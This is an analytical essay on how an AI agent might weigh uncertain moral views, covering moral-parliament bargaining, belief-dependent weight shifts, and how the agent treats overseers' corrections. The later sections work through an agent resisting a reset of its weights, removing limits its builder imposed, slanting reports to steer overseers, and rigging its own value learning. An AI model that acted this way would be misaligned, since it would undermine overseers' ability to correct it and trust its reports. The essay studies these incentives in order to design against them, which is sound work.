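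Even prevention's total share over the two years need not stay at 20%. Both sides gain from any deal that gives prevention between 27 and 79 units in year one and none in year two. Almost all of the gain goes to the long-run view at the lower end of that range and to the catastrophe view at the upper end. The Nash bargaining formula, weighted by credence and with the fixed shares as the disagreement point, gives prevention about 37 units. The method that Lloyd tentatively adopts picks the middle of the range, about 53. Prevention's share of the 200 units could therefore be 19% or 27%, depending on the builder's choice of bargaining method.

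Sempere objects to negotiated values, calling them "dangling" because they depend on arbitrary matters such as each side's bargaining position, and suggests that a funder would probably do better to ask how much it values results in each cause and then maximise the total. Sempere admits that nobody can do this well yet, because estimates are fairly advanced for global health but very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. Sempere expects better estimates to cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions.

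For the agent in the running example, Sempere's preferred solution amounts to maximising expected choiceworthiness, which requires an exchange rate that many builders chose shares to avoid. The essay also mentions that the delegates could instead negotiate a rate for the agent to follow. In the two-year example, it is hard to find a rate that both sides would accept. If a day of prevention is worth more than a third of a day on the project but less than three days, the whole first budget goes to prevention and the whole second budget to the project, so each gets 300 days. The long-run delegates would veto this, because fixed shares give them 320. At any rate below a third, prevention gets nothing in either year, so the catastrophe delegates would veto it.

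The swap is possible only at a rate of exactly a third, and at that rate the agent is indifferent about how to spend the first year's money. The agreement would therefore have to specify the amounts as well as the rate. This problem arises because prices are constant. If each further day of prevention cost more than the last, a range of rates could produce a division that both sides accepted. With constant prices, a tradable endowment is easier to specify.

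### Deals across possible worlds

The swap exchanges spending in one year for spending in another. In 2014, Wei Dai raised a harder problem, which involves trades between possible worlds. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but cosmology now suggests a finite limit. Dai imagined two people, Tom and Eve, at the earlier time, when both possibilities seemed equally likely. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They agree that if the universe turns out to be limited, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million. If it turns out to be vastly larger, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom accepts because money could do far more good, by his utilitarian standard, in the larger universe.

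Now suppose Tom and Eve are delegates in one person's moral parliament. The universe has turned out to be limited, so Tom's side has traded away its influence. The person should apparently stop caring much about the long-run future, although no moral argument has lowered their credence in total utilitarianism.

The running example can produce the same result. Suppose the future is equally likely to be large or small. A unit spent on the long-run project does 100 times as much good if the future is large, while a unit of prevention does the same good either way. The agent will have 100 units to spend once it knows which future it faces.

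| Arrangement | Prevention's units if the future is large | Prevention's units if the future is small | Expected value on the catastrophe view | Expected value on the long-run view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4,040 |
| Deal across worlds | 0 | 70 | 35 | 5,015 |

The two columns of expected values use separate scales, so values can only be compared within a column. Both sides would gain from any deal that gave prevention nothing in the large future and more than 40 units in the small one. Under a deal at 70 units, the middle of that range, the agent would spend 70% of its budget on a view in which it has 20% credence if the future turned out to be small.

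Dai restated the argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), saying that since one should have made such a deal, it would be rational to behave as if one had. Dai granted that a total utilitarian may not accept this. A year later, in the online discussion *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai called the puzzle a central open problem for moral parliaments and for moral uncertainty in general, and found it strange that philosophers had written so little about it.

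A person who never made the deal can reject the conclusion by denying that people should act on agreements they should have made but didn't. A builder can't rely on that reply if the agent can edit itself before it learns how large the future is. Such an agent can write the deal into its code, and both sets of delegates would vote to do so. Forbidding the deal would lower the expected value for both sets, so both would also have reason to remove the ban.

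### The contracts the delegates would have made

Lloyd's solution is for the agent to follow the contracts its theories would have made if they had always had its present evidence. It can ignore the ones they made earlier with less evidence, because he thinks it inappropriate for an agent to be governed by "the dead hand of her past evidence". If the long-run delegates had known that the future was small, they would not have sold their share of spending in it, so the deal lapses and prevention gets 20 units. If the future is large, the catastrophe delegates get their 20 units back for the same reason.

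The swap between years passes this test because it depended on known prices, not on ignorance. Lloyd's proposal therefore keeps the useful trades over time and cancels the deals that led to Dai's puzzle. This is a considerable improvement for a builder who wants spending to reflect the agent's current credences.

However, it also cancels insurance, as one of Lloyd's own examples shows. Two theories have equal credence, and there is a 20% chance that the agent will receive a second budget of 100 units. The first theory considers one use of the second budget extremely bad, while the second theory strongly prefers that use to a safer one. The first theory's imaginary agent therefore gives up its 50 units of the present budget. In return, the second theory's imaginary agent agrees to move about 25 of its 50 units of any second budget to the safer use.

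If the money arrives, the contract as written puts about 75 units into the safer use. Lloyd's proposal puts only about 55 there, because the second agent would have asked for better terms had it known the money was coming. The first agent gives up just as much but gets 5 units of protection instead of 25. This is like letting an insurer wait until after a fire to set the premium at what it would have charged had it known the fire was coming.

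Lloyd might answer that, as he explicitly assumes, the decision maker could in principle have known about the money. That is a good reason to revise a contract when the agent overlooked available evidence, but a weaker one when the matter was still open and the contract was meant to share the risk.

This weakness makes the proposal unstable for an agent that can edit itself. Before the size of the future is known, the delegates can compare two rules. Lloyd's rule gives expected values of 20 and 4,040, the same as fixed shares, while a rule that enforces contracts as written gives 35 and 5,015. Both sides prefer the second rule, so a theory on which the agent does whatever its imaginary agents agree to do would seem to recommend adopting it. Lloyd stipulates that the imaginary agents believe their contracts about later choices will be rigorously enforced, but an agent that had read its own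 code would know that new evidence can cancel them.

### When the credences change

Lloyd treats changes of moral opinion the same way as changes of evidence. Suppose one theory's agent gives up resources now for a promise of resources later, and the decision maker then loses most of their credence in that theory. Lloyd thinks the theory's claim to those later resources should shrink. So for each new decision, he imagines all the past decisions again, with each theory's share matching the decision maker's present credence in it, and works out which contracts the theories' agents would have made.

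Lloyd's method can reduce a view's share to account for money the view never received. In the two-year example, suppose a good argument raises the agent's credence in the catastrophe view from 20% to 50% after the first year. If the credence had been 50% all along, the obvious contract would have given prevention the whole first budget and the project the whole second one. Lloyd's method therefore gives prevention nothing in year two, even though prevention received only 40 units in year one, when the credence was lower. The agent now thinks the two views are equally likely to be right, but the catastrophe view has received only a fifth of the money over the two years.

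Lloyd discusses a related case in which the agent fails to carry out the first half of a contract. He holds that the second half still stands, since the theory that lost out did determine what the agent should have done. This may not satisfy a builder who wants prevention work to happen. In the two-year example, though, the agent did what it should have done with a 20% credence, so there is no earlier failure to object to. One remedy is to record the units each side has actually received and count only those against that side.

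In deals across worlds, the contract can allow for moral learning. The 70 units promised to prevention in the small future are 3.5 times its original 20. The delegates could write that multiple into the contract instead of the amount. If the agent's credence in the catastrophe view fell to 2%, prevention would get 7 units, and if it rose to 25%, prevention would get 87.5. As with forecasts, the agent's possible future credences must average 20%, so the expected amount would still be 70. This holds only if the moral evidence is unrelated to the size of the future and the credence stays below about 29%, where prevention would get the whole budget. Within those limits, delegates who share the agent's doubts have no reason to refuse the clause, and delegates who are certain of their own theories should want it, as they would in a merger.

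### Binding deals and later reflection

The agent could avoid many of these difficulties by making no binding deals until it had learned and reflected more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines the downsides of waiting. It concerns agreements between states or individuals before an intelligence explosion, a period of enormously faster AI progress, but much of its reasoning applies to views within one agent.

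Some deals are possible only while both parties are uncertain about the outcome. In Forethought's main example, two powers each have an even chance of taking control of 10,000 units of resources, and the loser gets 1. If each values resources logarithmically, a guaranteed 100 units is as good to it as the gamble. A deal therefore needs only 200 units to match the gamble for both, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. If one side's chance rises to 90%, the surplus falls to about 6,000, and at 99% it is about 880.

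Waiting reduces this surplus on average, even for powers that start with unequal chances. An unbiased forecast's expected rises and falls cancel out, but a move away from even odds shrinks the surplus more than an equal move towards them increases it. The side that is ahead may still want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it enough of the present surplus to make an early deal worthwhile for both.

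The gains can be small, however, for a view that already has most of the budget. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava thinks resources would do 100 times as much good if a certain moral theory proved correct, which has a 10% chance. She and Ben each have 50 units whatever happens. She can nearly double her expected impact by buying all of Ben's units for that case, but she can't do better than that, however high the stakes, because Ben has only 50 units to sell. In the running example, the long-run view starts with 80 units in every world, so no deal can increase its influence in the large future by more than a quarter. The catastrophe view could increase its share in the small future up to fivefold. A builder who gives most weight to the long-run view therefore has less to lose by waiting.

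The case for waiting is that the agent may not yet understand the decision. Forethought distinguishes regretting a reasonable choice, such as buying insurance that was never needed, from regretting a mistake, such as selling a valuable claim after misunderstanding what it was for. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold them almost at once for trivial sums. An agent with a poor grasp of the long-run view might similarly let its delegates trade away that view's influence for too little.

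Forethought proposes several safeguards. The parties could agree to void a deal if a later AI model, chosen in advance, judged that the deal was poorly conceived when they made it. One advantage over Lloyd's proposal is that a deal that merely turned out badly for one side would stand. But it is hard to find a judge that can reliably tell bad luck from bad judgement. The parties could also renegotiate in stages, as the signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty did by providing for a review after 30 years. But a party that expects renegotiation may use the time before it to strengthen its position, and the original agreement may then collapse.

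A limit on the size of the stakes seems more robust because it needs no judge. Forethought suggests, for example, that nobody could commit more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. If the delegates in the running example could sell at most half of their share in any possible world, prevention would always have at least 10 units. In a small future it could have up to 60, instead of up to 100 without the limit. The same limit on each year's budget would produce the 10-unit minimum that kept the prevention team going in the two-year example.

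Forethought does not think any of these safeguards is fully reliable, and it tentatively favours allowing the most promising early deals, gradually and with limits. But an agent that can edit itself could remove those limits. Delegates who trusted their own judgement would vote unanimously to do so, because the limits prevent trades that both sides expect to gain from. The builder would therefore have to keep control of the limits outside the agent.

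## Checking what happens when the views make different forecasts

In every trade described so far, both sets of delegates knew the same prices and gave the same chances to a large and a small future. Suppose instead that the catastrophe delegates think the world has a 50% chance of surviving the year, while the long-run delegates put the chance at 99%. Both sides can then expect to gain by betting their influence over the agent on whether the world survives.

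### Harsanyi's theorem

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about parties who have the same beliefs. Under this theorem, an agent acting for several such parties achieves a Pareto-optimal policy by maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another.

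In the running example, maximising expected choiceworthiness is one such sum, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Harsanyi's theorem does not require these particular weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal. But once the parties have agreed on weights, and if they and the agent all have the same beliefs, the agent has no reason to change the weights as it learns more.

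### How different beliefs make the weights move

Critch and Russell asked what replaces the fixed sum when the parties, whom they call principals, have different beliefs. They describe each principal's outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully see. Each model contains the possible states of the world, the available actions, the observations the agent might receive, the probabilities that connect them, and the principal's utility for each course of events. The probabilities and utilities may differ between the models, but the actions, observations and number of steps must be the same so that both principals can evaluate the same policy.

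Their argument has three steps.

1. The agent may toss a coin at the start to choose between policies. Each policy gives a pair of expected scores, one for each principal, calculated from that principal's own beliefs. Because of the coin, any point between two achievable pairs is also achievable, so the achievable pairs form a convex shape. Every point on the outer edge of such a shape maximises some weighted sum of the two scores. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights that add up to 1.
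2. The weights can double as probabilities. Imagine that a hidden coin lands heads with probability w₁. If it does, the world works as principal 1 believes and only principal 1's utility counts. Otherwise, the same holds for principal 2. The expected score in this single problem is exactly the weighted sum from step 1, so a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two principals if and only if it is optimal for the combined problem. Critch and Russell call this the Mixture Lemma.
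3. An agent solving the combined problem never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the principal gave to those observations.

At each step, the agent therefore chooses the action with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[U₂]

Here P₁ is the probability that principal 1 gave to the observations, given what the agent has done. E₁[U₁] is the utility that principal 1 would now expect from the action. If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so they don't affect the choice, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

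Critch and Russell illustrate the result with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them, and a whole cake is worth 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects

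0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

No fixed weights produce this policy. Suppose the robot gives Alice's utility weight r and Bob's weight 1 − r. Once it has seen the cake, giving everything to Alice scores 30r, giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting scores 20. None of these scores depends on the colour, so Bob always gets the cake if r is below 1/3, Alice always gets it if r is above 2/3, and they share it if r is in between. At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could choose between them based on the colour. But Alice would never get more than half, so she could expect at most 20. At exactly 2/3, the same is true of Bob.

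If the weights start equal and then move, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, which beats the 20 for splitting it. A milder disagreement would move the weights without changing what the robot does. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, a red cake would raise Alice's weight to 0.6. Giving her the whole cake would then score 18, so the robot would still split it.

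### What a safe year does to the weights

In the running example, the catastrophe view starts with a weight of 20%. Its delegates gave survival a 50% chance each year and the long-run delegates gave it 99%, so the weight falls to 11.2% after one safe year and 3.1% after three, exactly as the credence in "soon" did. But "soon" was a claim about the facts, whereas here the agent is reducing the weight it gives to the catastrophe view's values, although nobody has offered a moral argument against them. If both views made the same forecasts, the weight would stay at 20% however many safe years went by.

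If the scores in the original table still hold, the agent funds prevention as long as the catastrophe view's weight is above about 5%. It therefore spends its whole budget on prevention for three years, then moves all of it to the long-run project.

Critch considers taking the hidden coin literally, as a belief that ties how the world works to what is worth pursuing. He finds this somewhat unnatural, and notes that people often regard mixing "is" and "ought" like this as a type error. He also suggests that someone whose priorities shifted this way might feel they had answered a moral question. So if the agent's records show a drop from 20% to 3.1%, the agent has not necessarily learned anything about morality.

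A single agent normally has one set of forecasts, and a moral view by itself contains none. Forecasts can differ between views if the agent acts for two groups of people who disagree about what will happen, or if the builder models each view on its typical supporters and copies their expectations along with their values. Lloyd avoids this by stipulating that each theory's imaginary agent has the credences about the future that the real agent's evidence best supports.

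### Why the catastrophe delegates want to spend early

If the catastrophe happens, the catastrophe delegates win their bet, and their view's weight rises from 20% to 92.6%. But if the catastrophe would also destroy the agent or its budget, they would have nothing left to direct, and their weight would fall in every future where the agent still has money. They therefore have good reason to take their winnings in advance.

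The two sides can trade because their forecasts differ. Next year's budget will exist only if the world survives, so the catastrophe delegates value a unit of it at half a unit of this year's budget, while the long-run delegates value it at 0.99 of a unit. Suppose the agent has 100 units this year and will have another 100 next year if it survives. Assume that each side counts only its own kind of work, that a unit does equal good in either year, and that the work doesn't affect the forecasts. Under the early deal in the table, the catastrophe delegates give up their 20 units next year for 15 extra units now.

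| Arrangement | Prevention's units this year | Prevention's units next year | Value the catastrophe delegates expect | Value the long-run delegates expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 20 | 20 | 30 | 159.2 |
| Early deal | 35 | 0 | 35 | 164 |

Both sides gain at any price between 10 and 19.8 units because they differ in how confident they are of reaching the second year. The swap between years in the earlier example depended instead on changing prices.

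The catastrophe delegates also have reason to ask for a higher starting weight. If each side values its own spending logarithmically, maximising the weighted sum gives each side a share of the budget equal to its current weight. With a starting weight of 20%, prevention gets 20 units this year and 11.2 next year. This is worse for the catastrophe delegates than fixed shares, so they would veto it. With a starting weight of 25%, prevention gets 25 units this year and about 14 next year, and both sides slightly prefer this to fixed shares. A builder who sets the starting weights equal to the credences and then lets them move may therefore be offering a bet that one side would refuse.

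Using influence early is also risky, because the catastrophe delegates may have none left if the danger becomes acute in year ten. They lose less influence if their forecast allows for a late danger. For example, if they give equal credence to a hazard of 50% a year and one of 1% a year, their view's weight never falls below 11.1%, because half of their credence is in the 1% forecast, which the other side shares.

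A bet on a precursor is better still, because it can be settled before the catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe delegates think some warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing this year, and the long-run delegates give it 1%. If it appears, the catastrophe view's weight rises to 92.6% while there is still a budget to spend. A builder who wants prevention money to be available when the danger is greatest should therefore make sure the agent's observations include such signs.

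### Watching an agent settle a bet

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that works this way. It moves around a grid called FrozenLake, where the ice may be slippery. Its two principals want it to reach different goals. Principal 1 believes that every move succeeds, while Principal 2 believes that each move has a 20% chance of sending the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

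In one run, every move succeeded. The agent first headed for principal 2's goal, but after eight successful moves it turned towards principal 1's. Principal 1 had been certain of those eight successes, while principal 2 had given them a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17%. In the other run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Principal 1's weight dropped to zero at once, and the agent went to principal 2's goal.

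Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each point by running 100 simulations from each position under that principal's beliefs. In the first run, principal 2 remained hopeful until the agent turned away. In the second, principal 1 could see after one move that the agent would never reach its goal. Desai and colleagues worry that a losing party may then be tempted to end the cooperation. In both runs the agent settled bets as the theorem predicts, but the principals had no way to quit, so the runs cannot show whether real parties would keep cooperating.

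Principal 1 lost all its influence after one slip because it had given slips zero probability. The same could happen to the long-run view if its delegates were certain that a warning sign would never appear and a faulty sensor then reported one. A builder should therefore keep both sides from giving zero probability to anything the agent might observe.

### Commitment, common knowledge and honest forecasts

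A Pareto-optimal policy is optimal given the principals' beliefs before the agent has observed anything. Later, the side that lost its bets would often prefer to cancel them. After three safe years, the catastrophe delegates would probably vote to restore their 20%. If edits need unanimity, the long-run delegates can block that change. But if the agent followed Lloyd's rule of enforcing only the contracts its theories would have made with its present evidence, survival would cancel the second half of the early deal, and prevention would get its 20 units next year on top of the 35 it had already received.

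Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's starting beliefs and still disagree. If Alice found out that Bob expected a green cake because he had seen the baker's icing, she would change her forecast and call off the bet. Delegates within one agent can easily know each other's starting beliefs, because they share a memory. But sharing a memory also means they have all seen the same evidence, so it is harder to explain why they still disagree.

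Another problem, which Critch leaves to future work, is that principals may have an incentive to misstate their beliefs. In the running example, suppose the catastrophe delegates believe that the hazard is 50% a year but report 30%, and the agent reduces its score for prevention in proportion, from 100 to 60. The catastrophe view now needs a weight of 7.7% instead of about 5% to direct the budget, but its weight falls more slowly and is still 8.1% after three safe years. The delegates therefore get four years of prevention funding instead of three. They can't understate the hazard too much, because if they reported 1%, the score would drop to 2 and prevention would get nothing even in the first year.

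### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

The case for letting the weights move is that both sides prefer it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement is not always enough. People may prefer the same option for the same reasons, or only because their values and beliefs both differ and the differences cancel out. Mongin calls the second case spurious unanimity and holds that a group need not respect it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each expects to win.

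Gilboa and colleagues propose applying the Pareto condition only to choices that involve identical beliefs. They prove that the group's utility function and probabilities are then weighted combinations of its members' utility functions and probabilities. In the running example, weights of 20% and 80% would give a pooled forecast of 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 99% = 89.2% for surviving the year. After a safe year, the pooled forecast would move towards the long-run delegates' forecast, but the weights on the two views' values would stay at 20% and 80%. A builder who regards the 20% as a moral credence would want the agent to behave this way.

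Pooling may not last if the agent can modify itself. If the delegates kept their own forecasts, both sides would expect to gain from the bet and would vote unanimously to allow it. The builder therefore has to give the delegates the pooled forecast as their own, which removes the disagreement.

A less strict test would keep some of these deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept trades based on differences in taste, because tastes cannot be wrong, but distrust trades that need incompatible beliefs. They require that a single set of beliefs could make the deal attractive to everyone. The swap between years in the earlier example passes this test because it depended only on known prices. The early deal, which trades 20 units next year for 15 now, fails because it benefits the catastrophe delegates only if the chance of survival is below 75%, and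 the long-run delegates only if it is above 75%. The cake bet also fails, since Alice needs the chance of red to be above 2/3 and Bob needs it below 1/3.

The seriousness of this objection seems to depend on whose beliefs conflict. If the delegates are imaginary parts of one agent, the agent has its own forecast, and letting its parts bet against each other serves no clear purpose. If the agent acts for two real groups, each may reject the other's forecast, and a ban on bets could make one of them refuse to share the agent. Critch and Russell are mainly concerned with this second kind of case. They fear that nations unable to agree on a shared AI system would race to build their own.

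Some difficulties remain even when people share the same beliefs. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses what earlier authors called complementary ignorance, in which people agree about a probability only because they have different private information. For instance, two teams might each estimate a 10% risk from different halves of the monitoring reports, when all the reports together would show a much higher risk. Delegates that share one memory should largely avoid this problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) concerns people who use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Even if they all have the same range, a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting their tastes.

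### What delegates would pay to learn which view is right

Shared forecasts have a drawback when the agent could learn more about ethics. Delegates who share the agent's doubts, as in the earlier oracle example, have no reason to give anything up for an inquiry.

Delegates may even have reason to oppose learning which theory is correct. In an example from Lloyd, an agent with 50% credence in each of two theories has 100 units to spend on X, Y or Z. Each unit of X scores 10 on one theory and −10 on the other. Z has the opposite scores, and Y scores 9 on both. Without more information, the delegates agree on Y and each side gets 900 points. If an infallible oracle revealed the correct theory, that theory would direct the whole budget. Delegates who shared the agent's doubts would then expect an average of zero points, from an even chance of 1,000 or −1,000. They would refuse the oracle's answer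 even if it were free, unless they could first agree to buy Y whatever the answer was.

Lloyd's remedy makes each imaginary agent certain of its own theory. Each then expects 1,000 points minus the fee, so both would support any fee below 100 points. An agent that maximised expected choiceworthiness would accept the same fees.

This remedy works by giving the delegates different forecasts about what a moral inquiry will find. Suppose the agent in the running example can pay for an inquiry that has a 60% chance of favouring the correct view. The catastrophe delegates give a finding for their view a probability of 60%, and the long-run delegates give it 40%. If that is the result, Critch and Russell's rule raises the catastrophe view's weight from 20% to

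0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27.3%

Conditionalisation also requires this of the agent's moral credence. The rule therefore gives the right result when the observation is moral evidence, although it moved weight for no moral reason after a safe year.

The delegates' agreement to pay for the inquiry is still spurious in Mongin's sense. Before the inquiry, the catastrophe delegates expect their view's weight to average 22.1% afterwards, and the long-run delegates expect theirs to average 80.5%. These add up to more than 100%, so the two sides can't both be right. The oracle in Lloyd's example would fail the no-betting test for the same reason. But its answer is still worth up to 100 points by the agent's own mixture, so the agent has a reason to pay that doesn't depend on the delegates' certainty. The agent has no similar reason to accept the bets about survival, because its own forecast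 doesn't support either side's expectation of winning.

Lloyd stipulates that his imaginary agents share their forecasts about the world and differ only about which moral theory is correct, so a good moral argument changes the weights but a year without catastrophe does not. A builder who adopts this design must still decide which observations count as moral evidence, and some are hard to classify. For example, interviews with survivors of a regional disaster might teach the agent both how likely a larger disaster is and how much it matters to prevent it.

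## Checking what repeated correction does to the mixture

Messages from overseers can be even harder to classify than interviews with survivors. If an overseer tells the agent that it gives the catastrophe view too little weight, the agent could treat this as evidence about which view is correct, a command about how to spend, or a direct edit to the stored 20%. One message may have much the same effect under all three readings, but the effects of a long series differ.

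| Reading | What a correction changes | What a repeat adds |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The credence | More, if it comes from an independent source |
| Command | The spending, while the credence stays the same | Nothing |
| Direct edit | The stored number | Nothing if it names a target, more if it is a nudge |

### Corrections as evidence

Suppose each overseer has an 80% chance of favouring whichever view is correct. A message favouring the catastrophe view is then four times as likely if that view is correct as if it is not, so under Bayes' rule the agent multiplies its odds by four. If the agent starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, one such message raises them to 4 to 4, or 50%. A second independent message raises them to 16 to 4, or 80%, and a third to 64 to 4, or 94%. A first message against the catastrophe view would have lowered the 20% to 5.9%.

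Suppose that all three messages come from one overseer, who repeats herself whatever the truth is. The first still moves the agent to 50%, but the other two add no evidence. If the agent counted all three as independent, it would reach 94%. After a year of monthly reminders counted the same way, its odds would be about 4 million to 1, and eleven independent overseers would have to say the opposite to bring it back to 50%.

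Most real cases fall in between. If there is an even chance that the overseer reconsidered the question before her second message, she had a 90% chance of repeating herself if the catastrophe view is correct and a 60% chance if it is not. The second message then multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the agent's credence from 50% to 60%. Two overseers who formed their opinions from the same essay raise the same problem, so the agent needs a record of where each correction came from.

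Under this reading, how much a correction changes the agent's credence depends on what the agent thinks of the overseer. If the agent thought she would favour the catastrophe view whether or not it was true, her correction would not change its credence at all. A builder who wants overseers to be able to overrule the agent therefore needs to do more than have it treat corrections as evidence.

### Commands and edits

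Commanding an agent to act on a particular weight doesn't change its credence. Suppose its credence is 20%. If one overseer tells it to act on a weight of 10% and another later tells it to act on 15%, it acts on 15% and its credence is still 20%. This is coherent, but the builder should store the credence and the commanded weight separately. Otherwise someone reading the file may think the agent's credence has changed when it is only following a command.

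A direct edit to the credence may not last. An agent that keeps its evidence and periodically recalculates its credences would replace an edited 10% with 20% at the next recalculation, even if it didn't intend to resist the edit. To make the edit last, the overseer would also have to change the agent's starting credences or how it evaluates the evidence.

Edits can also accumulate if overseers make them relative to the current weight. Suppose each edit moves the weight up or down by 5 percentage points with equal chance. Starting from 20%, the weight takes 64 edits on average to reach 0% or 100%, and has an 80% chance of reaching 0% first, even if no overseer wants to eliminate either view. Repeating an instruction to "set the weight to 20%" doesn't cause this drift.

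### When the agent would mind a yearly reset

A yearly reset to 20% does nothing if the 20% is a purely moral credence and no moral argument has moved it. The reset matters more if the weights depend on how accurate the two views' forecasts are, because each safe year then lowers the catastrophe view's weight.

If such an agent maximises expected choiceworthiness, it funds prevention as long as the weight is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. After one or two safe years the weight is above that threshold with or without a reset, so the agent loses nothing by accepting one. After three safe years without a reset, the weight would be 3.1%, and the project would score 9.7 points a unit against 8.0 for prevention. A reset that sends the budget to prevention would then lose about 1.7 points a unit by the agent's own estimate. The agent would give up almost 18% of that year's budget to avoid the reset.

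An agent that plans ahead might object sooner. A single reset after the first safe year would leave the weight at 6.0% two safe years later, which is enough to keep the budget on prevention. The agent therefore has a reason to block the first reset, even though that reset wouldn't affect its choices until later. If the reset happens anyway, the weight returns to 20%, and the agent would want to switch a year later than it otherwise would have.

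Under other rules, different corrections matter. Under My Favourite Theory, the project stays the favourite at both 3.1% and 20%, so the agent has no reason to object to the reset. With proportional shares, a reset from 11.2% to 20% after the first safe year moves 8.8 of every 100 units to prevention, and the long-run delegates object every year. A builder can use these differences to predict where resistance will come from, but an agent that accepts a correction because it changes nothing might still resist one that matters.

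### Steering the people who correct

An agent could try to influence the content of a correction instead of blocking it. Suppose the overseers plan to study both views and install the correct one, and will choose correctly if nobody interferes. The agent could make sure they install the catastrophe view by slanting its reports.

| Plan | Points a unit, scored by the view the agent ends up with | Points a unit, scored by its present credences |
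|---|---|---|
| Let the overseers learn honestly | 28 | 28 |
| Steer them to the catastrophe view | 100 | 24 |

The 28 is the value of learning which view is correct, calculated earlier. If the agent scores its plans by whichever view it ends up with, steering is worth 100, and the agent would spend up to 72 of its 100 units to steer. By its present credences, steering only ensures that it funds prevention whichever view is correct. That is worth 24, so the agent loses 4 points a unit by steering. The second column assumes that the agent treats the correct view as an unknown fact. An earlier check found that an agent that uses its present weights as fixed values has the opposite fault and would spend some of its units to avoid learning.

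*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates both faults with an agent that is evenly unsure whether baking cakes or killing people is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. In the naive version, the agent uses its current, divided values to judge what it would do after getting the answer. It values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. Asking is equally likely to lead to either, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. Causing three deaths without asking scores 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

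The sophisticated version, which uses the values the agent will have later, still fails if the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and score 1, whereas if it doesn't, its values stay divided and three deaths still score 1.5. The agent therefore avoids asking, and its values never reflect the answer it already knows. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have schemed to get the question asked.

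Armstrong's remedy resembles the conservation of expected evidence, and he calls it conservation of expected ethics. For every theory and every action open to the agent,

expected later credence in the theory, given the action = present credence in the theory

Steering the overseers breaks this rule because it would be certain to raise the credence in the catastrophe view from 20% to 100%. Honest learning has a 20% chance of raising it to 100% and an 80% chance of lowering it to zero, so the expected credence stays at 20%, as the rule requires.

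The rule has to hold given any fact, not only on average. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and a reliable source is about to tell it that the harder one is the right one to produce. By symmetry, its average credence in each stays at 50%. Yet it expects 1.5 points if it avoids the source and 1 if it listens, so it still has a reason to avoid the source. An overseer who always endorsed the view whose work was more expensive that year would create the same incentive. Armstrong admits he doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the full condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

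### Learning that an agent cannot rig

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) defined two versions of this idea for agents that learn what to value while acting on it. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy does not change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable.

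Their example is a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 points to someone who values banking, and medicine 1 point to someone who values medicine. If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one only reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly recommend banking and the father medicine, the child chooses its own values by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

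If each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other, the chance of banking is a half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents would disagree, the answer still depends on whom the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the father stood closer than the mother, and stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. The agent learned to ask the father because the walk was shorter. It scored 5.2 points by its own measure but 2.45 by the mother's standard. An agent built to follow the mother's answer scored 5.0.

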